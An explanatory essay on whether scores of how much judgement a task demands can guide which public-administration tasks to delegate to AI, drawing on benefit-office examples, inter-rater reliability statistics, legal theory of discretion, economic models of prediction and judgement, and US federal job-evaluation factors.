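# Measuring how much judgement a task requires before delegating it to AI

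## The basic terms of delegation and measurement

A common rule for delegating tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) is that routine work can go to AI and work requiring judgement should stay with staff. The British government reasoned this way when it estimated that 62% of the work of administrative assistants, its most junior civil servants, is routine and therefore open to automation. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reported the figure and noted that the department behind it had not published its method. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* compares AI in government to a good, fast intern, useful within limits but no replacement for judgement. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents in social science. Its table gives AI the tasks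 that someone can write out as instructions, such as synthesising literature or running an analysis, but marks generating theory "No" and judgement about the state of a field "Never".

To apply such a rule, an organisation needs to know how much judgement a task requires before anyone does it. Judgement demand is the extent to which a task calls for choices that its instructions and facts do not settle. A judgement score is a number or level meant to measure this demand in advance. Even accurate scores may not help an office decide what to delegate to AI, because it could find no link between the scores and where AI goes wrong.

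### Tasks, cases and delegation

A task is a kind of work with a stated goal, such as deciding late benefit claims. A case is one instance of a task, such as one person's late claim. A score applies to the task as a whole, but errors happen in individual cases, which vary a good deal. One late claimant sends a hospital letter that covers the whole period, while another insists that the notice never arrived, and nobody can show whether it did. An office that gives the task to AI may still want the AI to pass the second claim to an officer. Passing on a single case in this way is usually called deferral.

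Delegation means handing a task to an AI system to carry out, and assistance means getting its help while doing the task oneself. An officer who asks an AI system to summarise a claimant's letter, then reads the file and decides, is getting assistance, but one who gives the system the file and lets its decision go out has delegated the task. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), an index of how much work AI agents could take over, describes delegation as "a change of owner", whereas with assistance the owner stays the same however much faster the work goes. It also allows for partial delegation, in which the agent carries out substantial steps by itself but a person still performs at least one essential step or reviews the work before use.

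The software's capabilities also affect where the line falls. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) treats any use of an agent that can act on external systems as delegation, and points out that the risk varies with the action, because reading a record changes nothing while deleting one is hard to undo.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, along with clear limits on the role. The definition covers people as well as machines. When a task is delegated to software, the software may receive the authority to decide while a person remains accountable for the result, so it is worth checking which of the three has been transferred in a given arrangement.

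Job titles and official statements do not show whether a task has been delegated to AI. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process claims. Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, said that some of the department's employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology. The tools are assisting those employees if they check the output, but employees who pass it on unread have in effect delegated the task.

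### Three tasks from a benefits office

**Task A is computing a payment from verified income.** A real example is the calculation for Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for people with little income, which the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Income* (2026) explains. If a person receives $300 a month from another benefit, the agency ignores the first $20 and subtracts the remaining $280 of countable income from the full federal rate of $994, which leaves a payment of $714. The calculation for wages is slightly longer. From $317 in wages, the agency subtracts $20 and then $65, halves the remaining $232, and subtracts the resulting $116 from $994, which leaves a payment of $878. Everyone who follows the steps correctly gets the same answer.

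The word "verified" assumes that somebody has already decided which receipts count as income. The Administration's guide exempts, among many other things, small amounts that arrive "irregularly or infrequently". Task A requires more judgement in an office that includes this sorting in the task than in one that treats it as separate work. Any score therefore depends on what the office counts as part of the task.

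A task that requires little judgement can still cause harm. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe a case that Human Rights Watch documented in Universal Credit, a British benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period that began when the person applied. It added correctly but used the wrong period, so someone who received a monthly salary of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

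**Task B** is deciding whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing a deadline. This task is also covered by a rule in US law. Under the Social Security Administration's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980), the decision-maker considers what circumstances kept the claimant from acting on time, whether the agency misled the person, whether changes in the law caused a misunderstanding, and whether a physical, mental, educational or linguistic limitation interfered. The rule gives nine examples, including serious illness, a death in the immediate family and the loss of records in a fire. The list is open-ended, and the ninth example is "unusual or unavoidable circumstances". According to the Social Security Administration's *Extension of Time for Filing*, a local field office, an administrative law judge or an appeals body may make the decision, depending on who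 has the case.

The rule in Task B mentions illness but does not specify how ill a person must have been, or how to weigh illness against carelessness when a claimant's case involves both. In some files the evidence will favour one result, but in others two conscientious officers could reach opposite results and each give reasons that the rule permits. Such a decision is underdetermined, meaning that the evidence and the rules leave more than one defensible answer.

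**Task C is recommending whether a pilot programme should be extended.** Suppose the office has spent a year texting claimants before their deadlines. Fewer claimants missed their deadlines, but the messages cost money, some went to old numbers, and the branch that ran the pilot had volunteered and may have been keener than other branches. No regulation lists what to consider, so whoever writes the recommendation has to decide what counts as success, how far to trust the figures and what else the money could have bought.

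Most people would rank A, B and C from least judgement to most, but they may mean different things by judgement, such as freedom to choose, skill that is hard to write down, or the weighing of values.

### The argument for using judgement as the criterion

The ranking seems to imply a policy of delegating A, keeping C, and thinking about B. That policy is sound only if four premises hold.

1. Raters can agree in advance on how much judgement a task demands.
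2. Where the demand is high, AI errs more often, or its errors do more harm or are harder to catch.
3. The score adds something to what the task's length, its stakes and its verifiability already tell us.
4. People who keep the high-scoring tasks really do exercise the judgement.

If raters cannot agree (premise 1), whether a task is delegated depends on who scored it. Premise 2, which connects the score to a reason for caution, has some initial plausibility. On Task A, an AI system has a complete procedure to follow and an exact answer to reach, while on Task B it has to supply something the instructions leave out. But this reasoning does not establish the premise, and the Universal Credit case shows that tasks on the low side of the scale can involve serious harm.

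Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check a finished result. Across the three tasks, those that require more judgement are harder to check: a second calculation checks A in moments, whereas checking B means reading the file again. A judgement score might therefore predict trouble only because tasks that require more judgement are harder to check, in which case the office would do better to measure verifiability itself. There are many rival criteria. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on delegation, including complexity, criticality, duration, reversibility and subjectivity, but none is called judgement. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) used motivation, difficulty, risk and trust in a survey covering 100 tasks. Respondents rarely wanted AI in full control and strongly preferred designs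 in which a person leads. Of the four factors, trust tracked their preferences most closely. These preferences need not match where AI fails.

Premise 4 concerns the people who handle the tasks that are not delegated to AI. An office may keep Task B with its officers because it thinks the task needs judgement. But if the officers have forty files to close by evening and each file has an AI recommendation at the top, they may approve whatever the AI proposes without using the judgement the office pays them for.

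### Reliability and predictive validity

Premise 1 is a claim about reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach use a borrowed question to describe it, "can it be repeated?" Test–retest reliability is consistency when the same instrument is used at different times. The Universal Credit calculation lacked it, since a claimant on a steady salary could show a different income depending on the day the period began. Inter-rater reliability is consistency between different people scoring the same thing. A judgement score needs it before an office can treat the score as a fact about the task.

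Consistency does not make a score useful. For example, two raters who scored tasks by the number of words in their descriptions would agree almost perfectly. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) makes the same point about tests of AI agents, where judges can agree closely even when the test misrepresents real use.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts the outcome that people use it to forecast. For a judgement score, that outcome is AI error or harm. Jacobs and Wallach add the condition that the outcome must not already be part of the score. If a scoring scheme gives a task extra points when mistakes would be serious, high scores will go with serious mistakes because the designers built in that connection, and we learn nothing about judgement from it.

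*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states the accepted view in testing theory that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. The California State Personnel Board's manual on staff selection reproduces the practical consequence from the professional testing standards, which is that anyone who uses a test for a purpose nobody has validated must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary. Evidence that a scheme works well for setting salaries therefore doesn't validate it as a guide to delegation.

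### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

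Take two officers who each decide the same 100 claims. Each approves 70, and they agree on 80.

| | Officer 2 approves | Officer 2 refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 approves | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Officer 1 refuses | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the officers had decided independently at those rates, both would have approved 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the claims and both would have refused 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the officers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

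Published standards differ on whether a kappa of 0.52 is good enough. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch labels it "moderate", while McHugh's guide to kappa for health researchers treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. Caban considers the Landis and Koch labels unsuitable for AI evaluation and proposes at least 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use, but this threshold applies to a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count a small difference on an ordered scale as less disagreement than a large one, which suits judgement scores because they usually come in levels. By McHugh's method, the 95% confidence interval around the officers' 0.52 runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, so 100 claims are too few to show whether their agreement is above or below McHugh's 0.60 threshold.

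Kappa also has weaknesses. Its correction for chance assumes that raters guess independently and at rates matching their overall totals, which McHugh doubts. When nearly all cases fall into one category, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be much lower than the raw percentage agreement. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples in which the two agreed 94.2% of the time but kappa was only 0.555.

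The officers above were deciding claims, whereas the raters in Premise 1 read a description of a task and score how much judgement it needs. Low agreement among these raters means that the score is unreliable, but low agreement among officers may mean either that they are careless or that the task leaves room for several answers. McHugh treats disagreement as error, arguing that only one of two disagreeing raters can be right. That is reasonable for a laboratory sample, but on an underdetermined Task B file the rule may allow both officers' decisions.

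Some evidence suggests that ratings of tasks from written descriptions can be consistent. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate how far an agent could take over each of nearly 19,000 tasks, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.77. However, the models rated delegability rather than judgement, and both came from the same developer. The study also collected human ratings but did not record which person rated which task, so it does not measure how well people agree with one another.

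### Expected loss

Premise 2 mentions frequency, harm and difficulty of detection together. A short formula shows how they combine into expected loss, the harm to expect from delegating a task:

L = N × p × (1 − d) × c

N is the number of cases the AI handles in a given period, such as a year. The error rate p is the share of those cases it gets wrong, so the expected number of errors is N × p. Of those errors, d is the share caught before they do harm, and 1 − d is the share that goes uncaught. The average harm from an uncaught error is c, measured in money or another unit the office chooses. This average covers only uncaught errors because they may differ from typical ones, for example if checkers spot the glaring mistakes and miss the subtle ones.

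Several of the characteristics Tomašev and colleagues list fit into these terms. Verifiability determines d. Criticality and reversibility determine c, because an error the office can undo next week does less harm than one it can't undo. Judgement demand has no term of its own and affects the loss only if it raises p, lowers d or raises c. The number of cases matters as much as any of these, so a rare error on a very common task can cause more loss than a frequent error on an unusual one. The formula leaves out the effort of checking. If an officer redoes every case and catches every mistake, d is close to 1 but the office has saved no work.

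The same formula applies to people, and this exposes a gap in the argument. Premise 2 compares AI's performance on high-demand and low-demand tasks, but the office must choose between an AI system and an officer for the same task. If officers' performance falls more than the AI's from Task A to Task B, a high judgement score could be a reason to delegate.

Estimating p gets harder as judgement demand increases. On Task A, an error is any payment that differs from the correct sum. On Task B, a decision is clearly wrong if it misreads the evidence or goes outside the rule, but an unusual decision within the rule may not be an error, and someone has to decide whether it is before errors can be counted. On Task C, the office may never find out whether its decision was wrong, because it cannot both extend the pilot and end it.

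## Different meanings of "requires judgement"

People who say that a task requires judgement can mean at least five things:

- Rule gap: the instructions and the facts of a case leave more than one permissible outcome.
- Unsettled payoffs: nobody has specified what the possible outcomes are worth, so the best action is unclear even to someone who knows all the facts.
- Disagreement: competent people with the same information reach different answers.
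- Tacit skill: people can do the task well but cannot write down how they do it.
- Authority: someone must be entitled to make the decision and must answer for the outcome.

Of the five meanings, judgement demand as defined earlier covers rule gaps and unsettled payoffs. Disagreement is only a sign that one of these may be present. Tacit skill concerns how people do a task, and authority concerns who may do it. Sentencing offenders, for example, involves all five, which may be why people use one word for all of them, but many tasks involve only one or two.

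### Rule gaps and discretion

The standard account of rule gaps comes from *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart calls this feature of rules open texture. General words have a core of settled meaning, and outside it the person applying the rule has to decide whether a new case is similar enough to the plain ones.

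Hart gives two reasons why careful drafting cannot remove every gap. Rule-makers cannot foresee all the combinations of facts that will arise, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, whoever banned cars from the park chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but never considered whether quiet also mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. A rule gap can therefore conceal an unsettled payoff, and the official who fills the gap also decides how much quiet matters compared with the children's pleasure.

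Drafters can narrow a gap by fixing the meaning of a word in advance, but Hart warns that they then settle future cases blindly. An office can always lower a task's judgement score by writing a cruder rule. In Task B, for instance, the benefits office could define "serious illness" as three nights in hospital. Officers would agree more often, so the score would fall, but a claimant who spent a fortnight ill in bed at home would lose her appeal without anyone having considered whether she should.

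Some philosophers doubt that even the plain cases are free of judgement. In *Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart. Fuller asked about a working military truck that some people want to set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that we cannot tell whether the rule covers it until we ask what the rule is for. Similarly, the Universal Credit software that counted two monthly salaries in one period followed the wording of its rules but defeated their purpose. If Fuller is right, a rater who reads only the wording of a rule will sometimes give a low score to a task whose unusual cases need a lot of thought.

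When rules leave a choice open, lawyers usually speak of discretion, which is authority to choose between several permissible outcomes. Dworkin (1967) pointed out in *The Model of Rules* that people use the word in three ways. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because nobody can apply the word "experienced" mechanically. An official whose decision nobody else can review has discretion in another weak sense. Someone has discretion in the strong sense when no standard governs the choice, for example if the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men.

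Dworkin accused Hart and other legal positivists of giving judges strong discretion whenever the rules run out. He argued that even then judges are bound by principles, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* analyses a 1956 paper in which Hart also described discretion as reasoned and constrained, somewhere between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule.

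An AI system's error rate on Task B files depends on whether the office adopts Hart's view or Dworkin's. When two officers decide the same file differently, both decisions may be acceptable on Hart's view. On Dworkin's view, the officers are looking for the result that the law's principles best support, and at least one of them has missed it.

### Unsettled payoffs

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" more narrowly. Their paper *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) summarises decision theory as assigning probabilities to outcomes, which is prediction, and values to their consequences, which is judgement. They count any use of known information to generate new information as prediction, so both a diagnosis and a weather forecast are predictions.

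One of their examples is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. If approving a fraudulent payment costs £500 and refusing a genuine one costs £20 in lost goodwill, the bank should refuse whenever the probability of fraud is above 20/520, or about 4%. If refusing a genuine payment costs £100 instead, the threshold rises to 100/600, or about 17%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud in the first case and approve it in the second, and it cannot learn which case it is in by improving its fraud detection.

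The formal model appears in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), by the same three economists. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky action, which pays either R or r, where R > S > r. The world is in one of two states. Prediction reveals which state it is in, and judgement reveals whether the risky action pays R or r in a given state. Before any judgement, the decision-maker assigns the same probability, v, to the higher payoff in both states. The economists assume that the safe action is the better choice for someone with neither prediction nor judgement. They assume the same for someone who knows that the risky action pays R in only one state but cannot tell which state the world is in.

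Judgement is costly in the model because it takes time. In each period of thinking, the decision-maker works out the payoff with probability λ, and each period of delay multiplies the value of the eventual decision by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. The two combine into a single measure of the quality of judgement:

λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

This equals 1 when judgement is immediate and falls as judgement gets slower.

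Task C can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose the text messages in the pilot mainly helped either new claimants or long-standing ones, with equal probability, and the office does not know which. An AI system can find out from the records which group it was, but not whether helping that group is worth the cost of the messages. Letting the pilot lapse is the safe action and has a value of 6. Extending it has a value of 10 if helping the group is worthwhile and 0 if it is not. For each group, the office initially puts the probability that helping it is worthwhile at 50%.

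With a prediction and no judgement, extending the pilot has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, whichever group benefited. The office therefore lets the pilot lapse and gets 6, the same as without the AI. With immediate judgement and no prediction, the office extends the pilot only if helping each of the two groups would be worthwhile. The probability of that is 0.25, so the expected payoff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With both prediction and judgement, the office needs to consider only the group that actually benefited, and the expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

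When judgement is slower, the office also has to decide how much of it to attempt. The table gives the best expected payoff at four levels of quality.

| Quality of judgement (λ̂) | Without prediction | With prediction | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 6.21 | 7.36 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.70, judgement is so slow that the office takes the safe option whatever the AI predicts. From 0.75 to about 0.94, better judgement makes the prediction more valuable, so economists call the two complements. This happens because the office can use the prediction to choose which group to think about, and so wastes no effort on the other. Above 0.94, judgement is quick enough that the office would be willing to consider both groups even without a prediction. Further improvement then makes the prediction less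 valuable, and the two become substitutes. The economists prove that such a threshold exists in general, with complements below it and substitutes above.

An earlier draft, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lets the starting odds vary between the states and reaches a different condition. If the office already knows that messages to new claimants are worthwhile and messages to the others are not, a prediction is enough to decide and judgement adds little. Without that knowledge, prediction and judgement are complements. Task A resembles the case where the payoffs are known, because the law already fixes what to do with each kind of income and the office needs only the facts.

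On this account, better AI can increase the need for judgement in a task. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, add that full automation may become less likely as tools improve and judgement gains value, because someone must specify the judgement in advance. They also distinguish two kinds of judgement, one of which is payoff judgement, or knowing what to do once the facts are known, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis. Payoff judgement does not always complement a tool, because people put in less effort when a tool helps them, and the loss of effort can outweigh the gain.

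Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved, and in their model it always complements the tool. In each round, a worker spots an improvement with probability γ and gains M from making it, stopping when no further improvement comes to mind. The expected total gain is γM / (1 − γ), which is M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 4M for one with γ = 0.8. Software that doubles M therefore adds four times as much to the second worker's output. In Task C, an analyst needs opportunity judgement to notice that the pilot branch had volunteered and to ask whether that matters. A task description is unlikely to mention this ability, so a rater who works from the description may miss it.

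### Disagreement, tacit skill and authority

Disagreement is the easiest of the five to observe, and researchers have measured it in several professions. But it can come from carelessness, open rules, or differences in how people value the outcomes. Agreement is ambiguous too, because if a branch has always treated a lost letter as good cause, its officers will agree on every such file even though the rule is still open.

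The idea of tacit skill comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He quotes Polanyi's remark that no amount of instruction in the theory of the motor car can replace the skill of driving. For most of the history of computing, programmers had to write out every step, so they could not automate a skill that nobody could describe. Autor saw that machine learning offered a way around this obstacle, since a machine can learn from human examples and infer rules that people follow but cannot state.

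A task can require tacit skill without having a rule gap. A driver who takes a bend well cannot explain how, but there is no doubt whether the car stayed on the road. As infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains, Polanyi was interested in the hunches and informed guesses that lead scientists to discoveries, as well as physical skill, and these hunches too may turn out to be simply right or wrong.

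In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew a related distinction between how many exceptional cases people meet in their work and whether they can search for solutions to them in a known, logical way. When they can't, they rely on experience and intuition. Sorting a claimant's receipts into countable and exempt income produces many exceptions, but a clerk can look each one up. A glassblower may meet few exceptions and still be unable to say how to handle the glass. The clerk's work would score higher on a questionnaire about exceptions, and the glassblower's would score higher on one about the lack of a known procedure, although both questionnaires seem to be about judgement.

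Authority can exist where the other four are absent. Hart's example is the official scorer of a game, whose ruling is final even if it is plainly mistaken. The scoring rule still has a settled core, and a scorer who ignored it altogether would be running a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". The ruling is final because of the scorer's position, regardless of how much the rules settle. Dworkin's second weak sense of discretion, the power to decide without review, is the same idea. When a department says that only an officer can decide a late claim because the decision involves discretion, it may mean that the rule is open, or only that the officer's signature is what gives the decision legal effect. Some statutes use discretion to limit what a machine may decide, and they are ambiguous in the same way.

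### How the meanings come apart

The table applies the five meanings to five well-known kinds of work and to the three tasks from the benefits office. The entries for the scan cover only reading the image.

| Task | Rule gap | Unsettled payoffs | Disagreement | Tacit skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof that a computer can check | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Choosing a chess move | No | No | Often | Yes | No |
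| Reading a scan | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Sentencing an offender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Choosing a logo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Task A, computing a payment | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Task B, deciding good cause | In some cases | In some cases | In some cases | Partly | Yes |
| Task C, recommending on the pilot | Yes | Yes | Likely | Partly | Little |

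Chess shows that experts can disagree about a question with a definite answer. The rules determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, even if nobody can work out which. Two grandmasters may prefer different moves and be unable to explain why. They disagree because their ability to calculate is limited, and software that calculates better can resolve the disagreement.

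*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by Agrawal and colleagues, distinguishes judgement from prediction with an example from radiology. A machine reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Producing those figures is prediction. It takes great skill, much of it tacit, but whether the mass is malignant is a matter of fact. Deciding whether to do a biopsy requires judgement, because someone has to say how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. Radiology may therefore require judgement in deciding on a biopsy but not in reading the scan. The economists leave open whether a radiologist is the best person to make that judgement or whether it belongs with someone later in the process.

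A criminal sentence has all five features. The statute usually gives a range, and the judge has to weigh punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation and public safety to choose a sentence within it. Software might estimate the risk that the offender will reoffend, but that estimate can't establish how many months in prison a given reduction in risk would justify. A sentence has no legal force unless a court imposes it.

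The usual ranking of the three office tasks, from A (least judgement) to C (most), holds for rule gaps and unsettled payoffs but not for authority. Computing the payment in Task A involves no choices, but the agency must be entitled to issue it and must answer for it if it is wrong. The analyst who writes the recommendation in Task C has wide freedom, but someone else decides whether to approve the extension. A department that wants to keep "judgement" with its staff would therefore delegate A and keep C if it takes the word to mean open choices, but would have more reason to keep A than C if it takes the word to mean authority.

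Difficulty is also distinct from judgement demand. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and whether their solutions can break down was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. The problem had defeated mathematicians for generations, so hardly any task could be more difficult. But its statement fixed what would count as an answer, and nobody had to decide what a solution was worth or which of several permissible results to prefer. The task therefore required a great deal of tacit skill but had almost no judgement demand as defined here. Some judgement is still needed, because a person must confirm that the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians meant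 to ask.

The same event also led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Part of the dispute is factual, but the rest is about how much credit someone deserves for an approach that others carry through. No proof checker can settle that question, though discussing it takes no mathematical brilliance.

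The stakes of a task also vary independently of how much judgement it requires. A nurse who calculates a dose from a patient's weight follows a formula, but a mistake can kill the patient. A café owner choosing a logo has almost complete freedom and little to lose. Expertise is also a poor proxy for judgement. Reading a scan takes years of training, but ordinary jurors decide whether a driver took "reasonable care". Hart describes such standards as relying on common judgements of what is reasonable, and on balancing the harm a precaution prevents against the burden it imposes.

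Low verifiability is the property most easily mistaken for a need for judgement, because in both cases an outsider may be unable to tell whether a decision was right. When a claimant insists that a notice never arrived, the question has one true answer, but the officer may never find out what it is. A sergeant told to take any five men has a completely open choice, yet the lieutenant can check that he obeyed the order by counting the men. An office that measured the need for judgement by how hard decisions are to check would get both cases wrong.

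### The objection that judgement is whatever machines cannot do

A sceptic may reply that "judgement" has no definite meaning. People once said that recognising a face or playing good chess took judgement, and they stopped saying so once machines could do these things. On this view, "requires judgement" means only that machines cannot yet do the task, and a judgement score would need revising with every new model.

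History gives the objection some support. In 2014 Autor called the challenges of replacing workers in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity "immense", but AI agents have since solved mathematical problems that demand a great deal of creativity. The economists' model also rests on a dated assumption. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues stipulated that only humans can exercise judgement, reasoning that there was "no current way" for an AI to work out what people value, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed settings. By 2025 their position was less clear. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI provides aspects of both payoff judgement and opportunity judgement. But according to the summary of an interview published a month later, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal explains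 that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

The objection largely succeeds against tacit skill. Skills that people couldn't describe were hard to automate when programmers had to write out the steps, but that difficulty matters far less now that systems learn from examples. An organisation that scores tasks by asking "could you write down how you do this?" is measuring how hard they would be to automate with an older kind of software.

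It has much less force against unsettled payoffs. Suppose the benefits office has never decided how much worse it is to turn away a claimant with good cause than to accept one without it. A more capable AI system can estimate more accurately from the file whether the claimant is telling the truth, but the file does not contain the missing comparison. The system might infer it from thousands of past decisions, perhaps rather well if the officers were consistent. But the office would still have to decide whether to adopt the values implicit in those decisions, including any it would be reluctant to put in writing. If the system proposed its own values, perhaps more thoughtful than the officers', the office would have to decide whether to adopt those too. Rule gaps remain for a similar reason, since "good cause" is equally open to interpretation whoever reads it.

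Authority does not depend on ability. Even a law student who is more capable than the judge cannot sentence anyone. A legislature could let software decide late claims even if the software had not improved, and could withhold that power from a system that outperformed every officer in the country.

This reply shows that some demand for judgement will remain however good AI becomes, but not that a person should meet it in every case. The office could settle its payoffs once, in a policy that states how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, and then let an AI system apply the policy to ten thousand claims. Officers would still exercise judgement, but only when they wrote the policy and when a claim arose that they had not foreseen. A judgement score for deciding late claims would therefore be quite different before and after the office wrote the policy, even though the claimants and their reasons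 for being late would be the same.

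## Judgement scores from job evaluation and task analysis

Employers already set pay using scales on which a job's score falls when somebody writes better instructions for it. In job evaluation, raters read a description of a job, compare it with written levels on several factors, such as knowledge and supervision, and add up the points. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for grading federal jobs, has used one such scheme, the Factor Evaluation System, since the 1970s. OPM's *The Classifier's Handbook* (1991) describes it as the usual method for non-supervisory office work.

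The scheme is still in use. In *Hiring is hard* (Kupor, 2026), OPM's director announced USA Class, an AI tool that helps agencies write job descriptions for the scheme. According to OPM's *What is USA Class?*, the tool runs on OpenAI's language models and does not decide the grade, so human classifiers still score how much judgement a job requires, even when AI helped write its description.

### The Factor Evaluation System

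The system has nine factors. The point values below come from the Primary Standard, the master scale in OPM's *Introduction to the Position Classification Standards* (2009).

| Factor | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge required | 50 | 1,850 |
| 2. Supervisory controls | 25 | 650 |
| 3. Guidelines | 25 | 650 |
| 4. Complexity | 25 | 450 |
| 5. Scope and effect | 25 | 450 |
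| 6. Personal contacts | 10 | 110 |
| 7. Purpose of contacts | 20 | 220 |
| 8. Physical demands | 5 | 50 |
| 9. Work environment | 5 | 50 |

A job at the lowest level on every factor gets 190 points, the minimum for the bottom grade, GS-1. The top grade, GS-15, starts at 4,055 points. The knowledge factor accounts for about 41% of the maximum total and the guidelines factor for about 15%.

Factor 3 comes closest to measuring judgement demand. It covers the guidelines a worker has and the judgement needed to apply them, and it has five levels.

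| Level | Points | Guidelines | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | 25 | Specific and detailed, covering all important aspects of the work | The worker follows them strictly, and a supervisor must authorise any deviation |
| 3-2 | 125 | Established procedures and a number of specific guidelines | The worker chooses the most appropriate guideline, adapts it in minor ways, and refers cases that none of them fits |
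| 3-3 | 275 | Available, but not completely applicable or with "gaps in specificity" | The worker interprets and adapts them to specific cases, and recommends changes |
| 3-4 | 450 | Policies and precedents in general terms, scarce or of limited use | The worker departs from traditional methods, or develops new methods, criteria or proposed policies |
| 3-5 | 650 | Broad policy statements and basic legislation | The worker interprets their intent and develops applications, often as a recognised authority |

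Raters may not award points between two levels, so a job that exceeds level 3-3 but does not fully meet the intent of 3-4 gets the 275 points for 3-3. The points are weights for setting a grade. OPM gives 3-4 about 1.6 times as many points as 3-3, but this does not show that a job at 3-4 requires 1.6 times as much judgement, so only the order of the levels is of much use in deciding what to delegate.

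Factor 3 mostly measures rule gaps, one of the five meanings of "requires judgement" in the previous section. It is also partly separate from expertise. In OPM's published typical patterns, a GS-5 professional, usually a trainee, scores well above a GS-5 clerk on knowledge but below the clerk on guidelines (3-1 against 3-2), which means the trainee has less to decide. At higher grades, knowledge and guidelines scores rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them a senior employee's grade reflects.

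Factor 2, supervisory controls, covers how the supervisor assigns work, how much the worker decides alone and how closely anyone reviews the result. At level 2-1, the worker follows detailed instructions and asks about anything the instructions don't cover. At level 2-5, the supervisor sets a broad mission and normally accepts the results without significant change. This factor is close to a measure of authority, but OPM does not assign a higher level for lack of supervision alone. According to its handbook, many clerks work with considerable independence but still belong at the lower levels because their work gives them little opportunity to exercise judgement.

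The six levels of Factor 4, complexity, run from clear-cut tasks with "little or no choice" about what to do, through work with incomplete or conflicting data at level 4-4, to largely undefined problems at level 4-6. The factor combines the variety of the work with the difficulty of seeing what needs doing, so a job with many simple procedures can gain points for variety and lose them because it is easy to see what needs doing.

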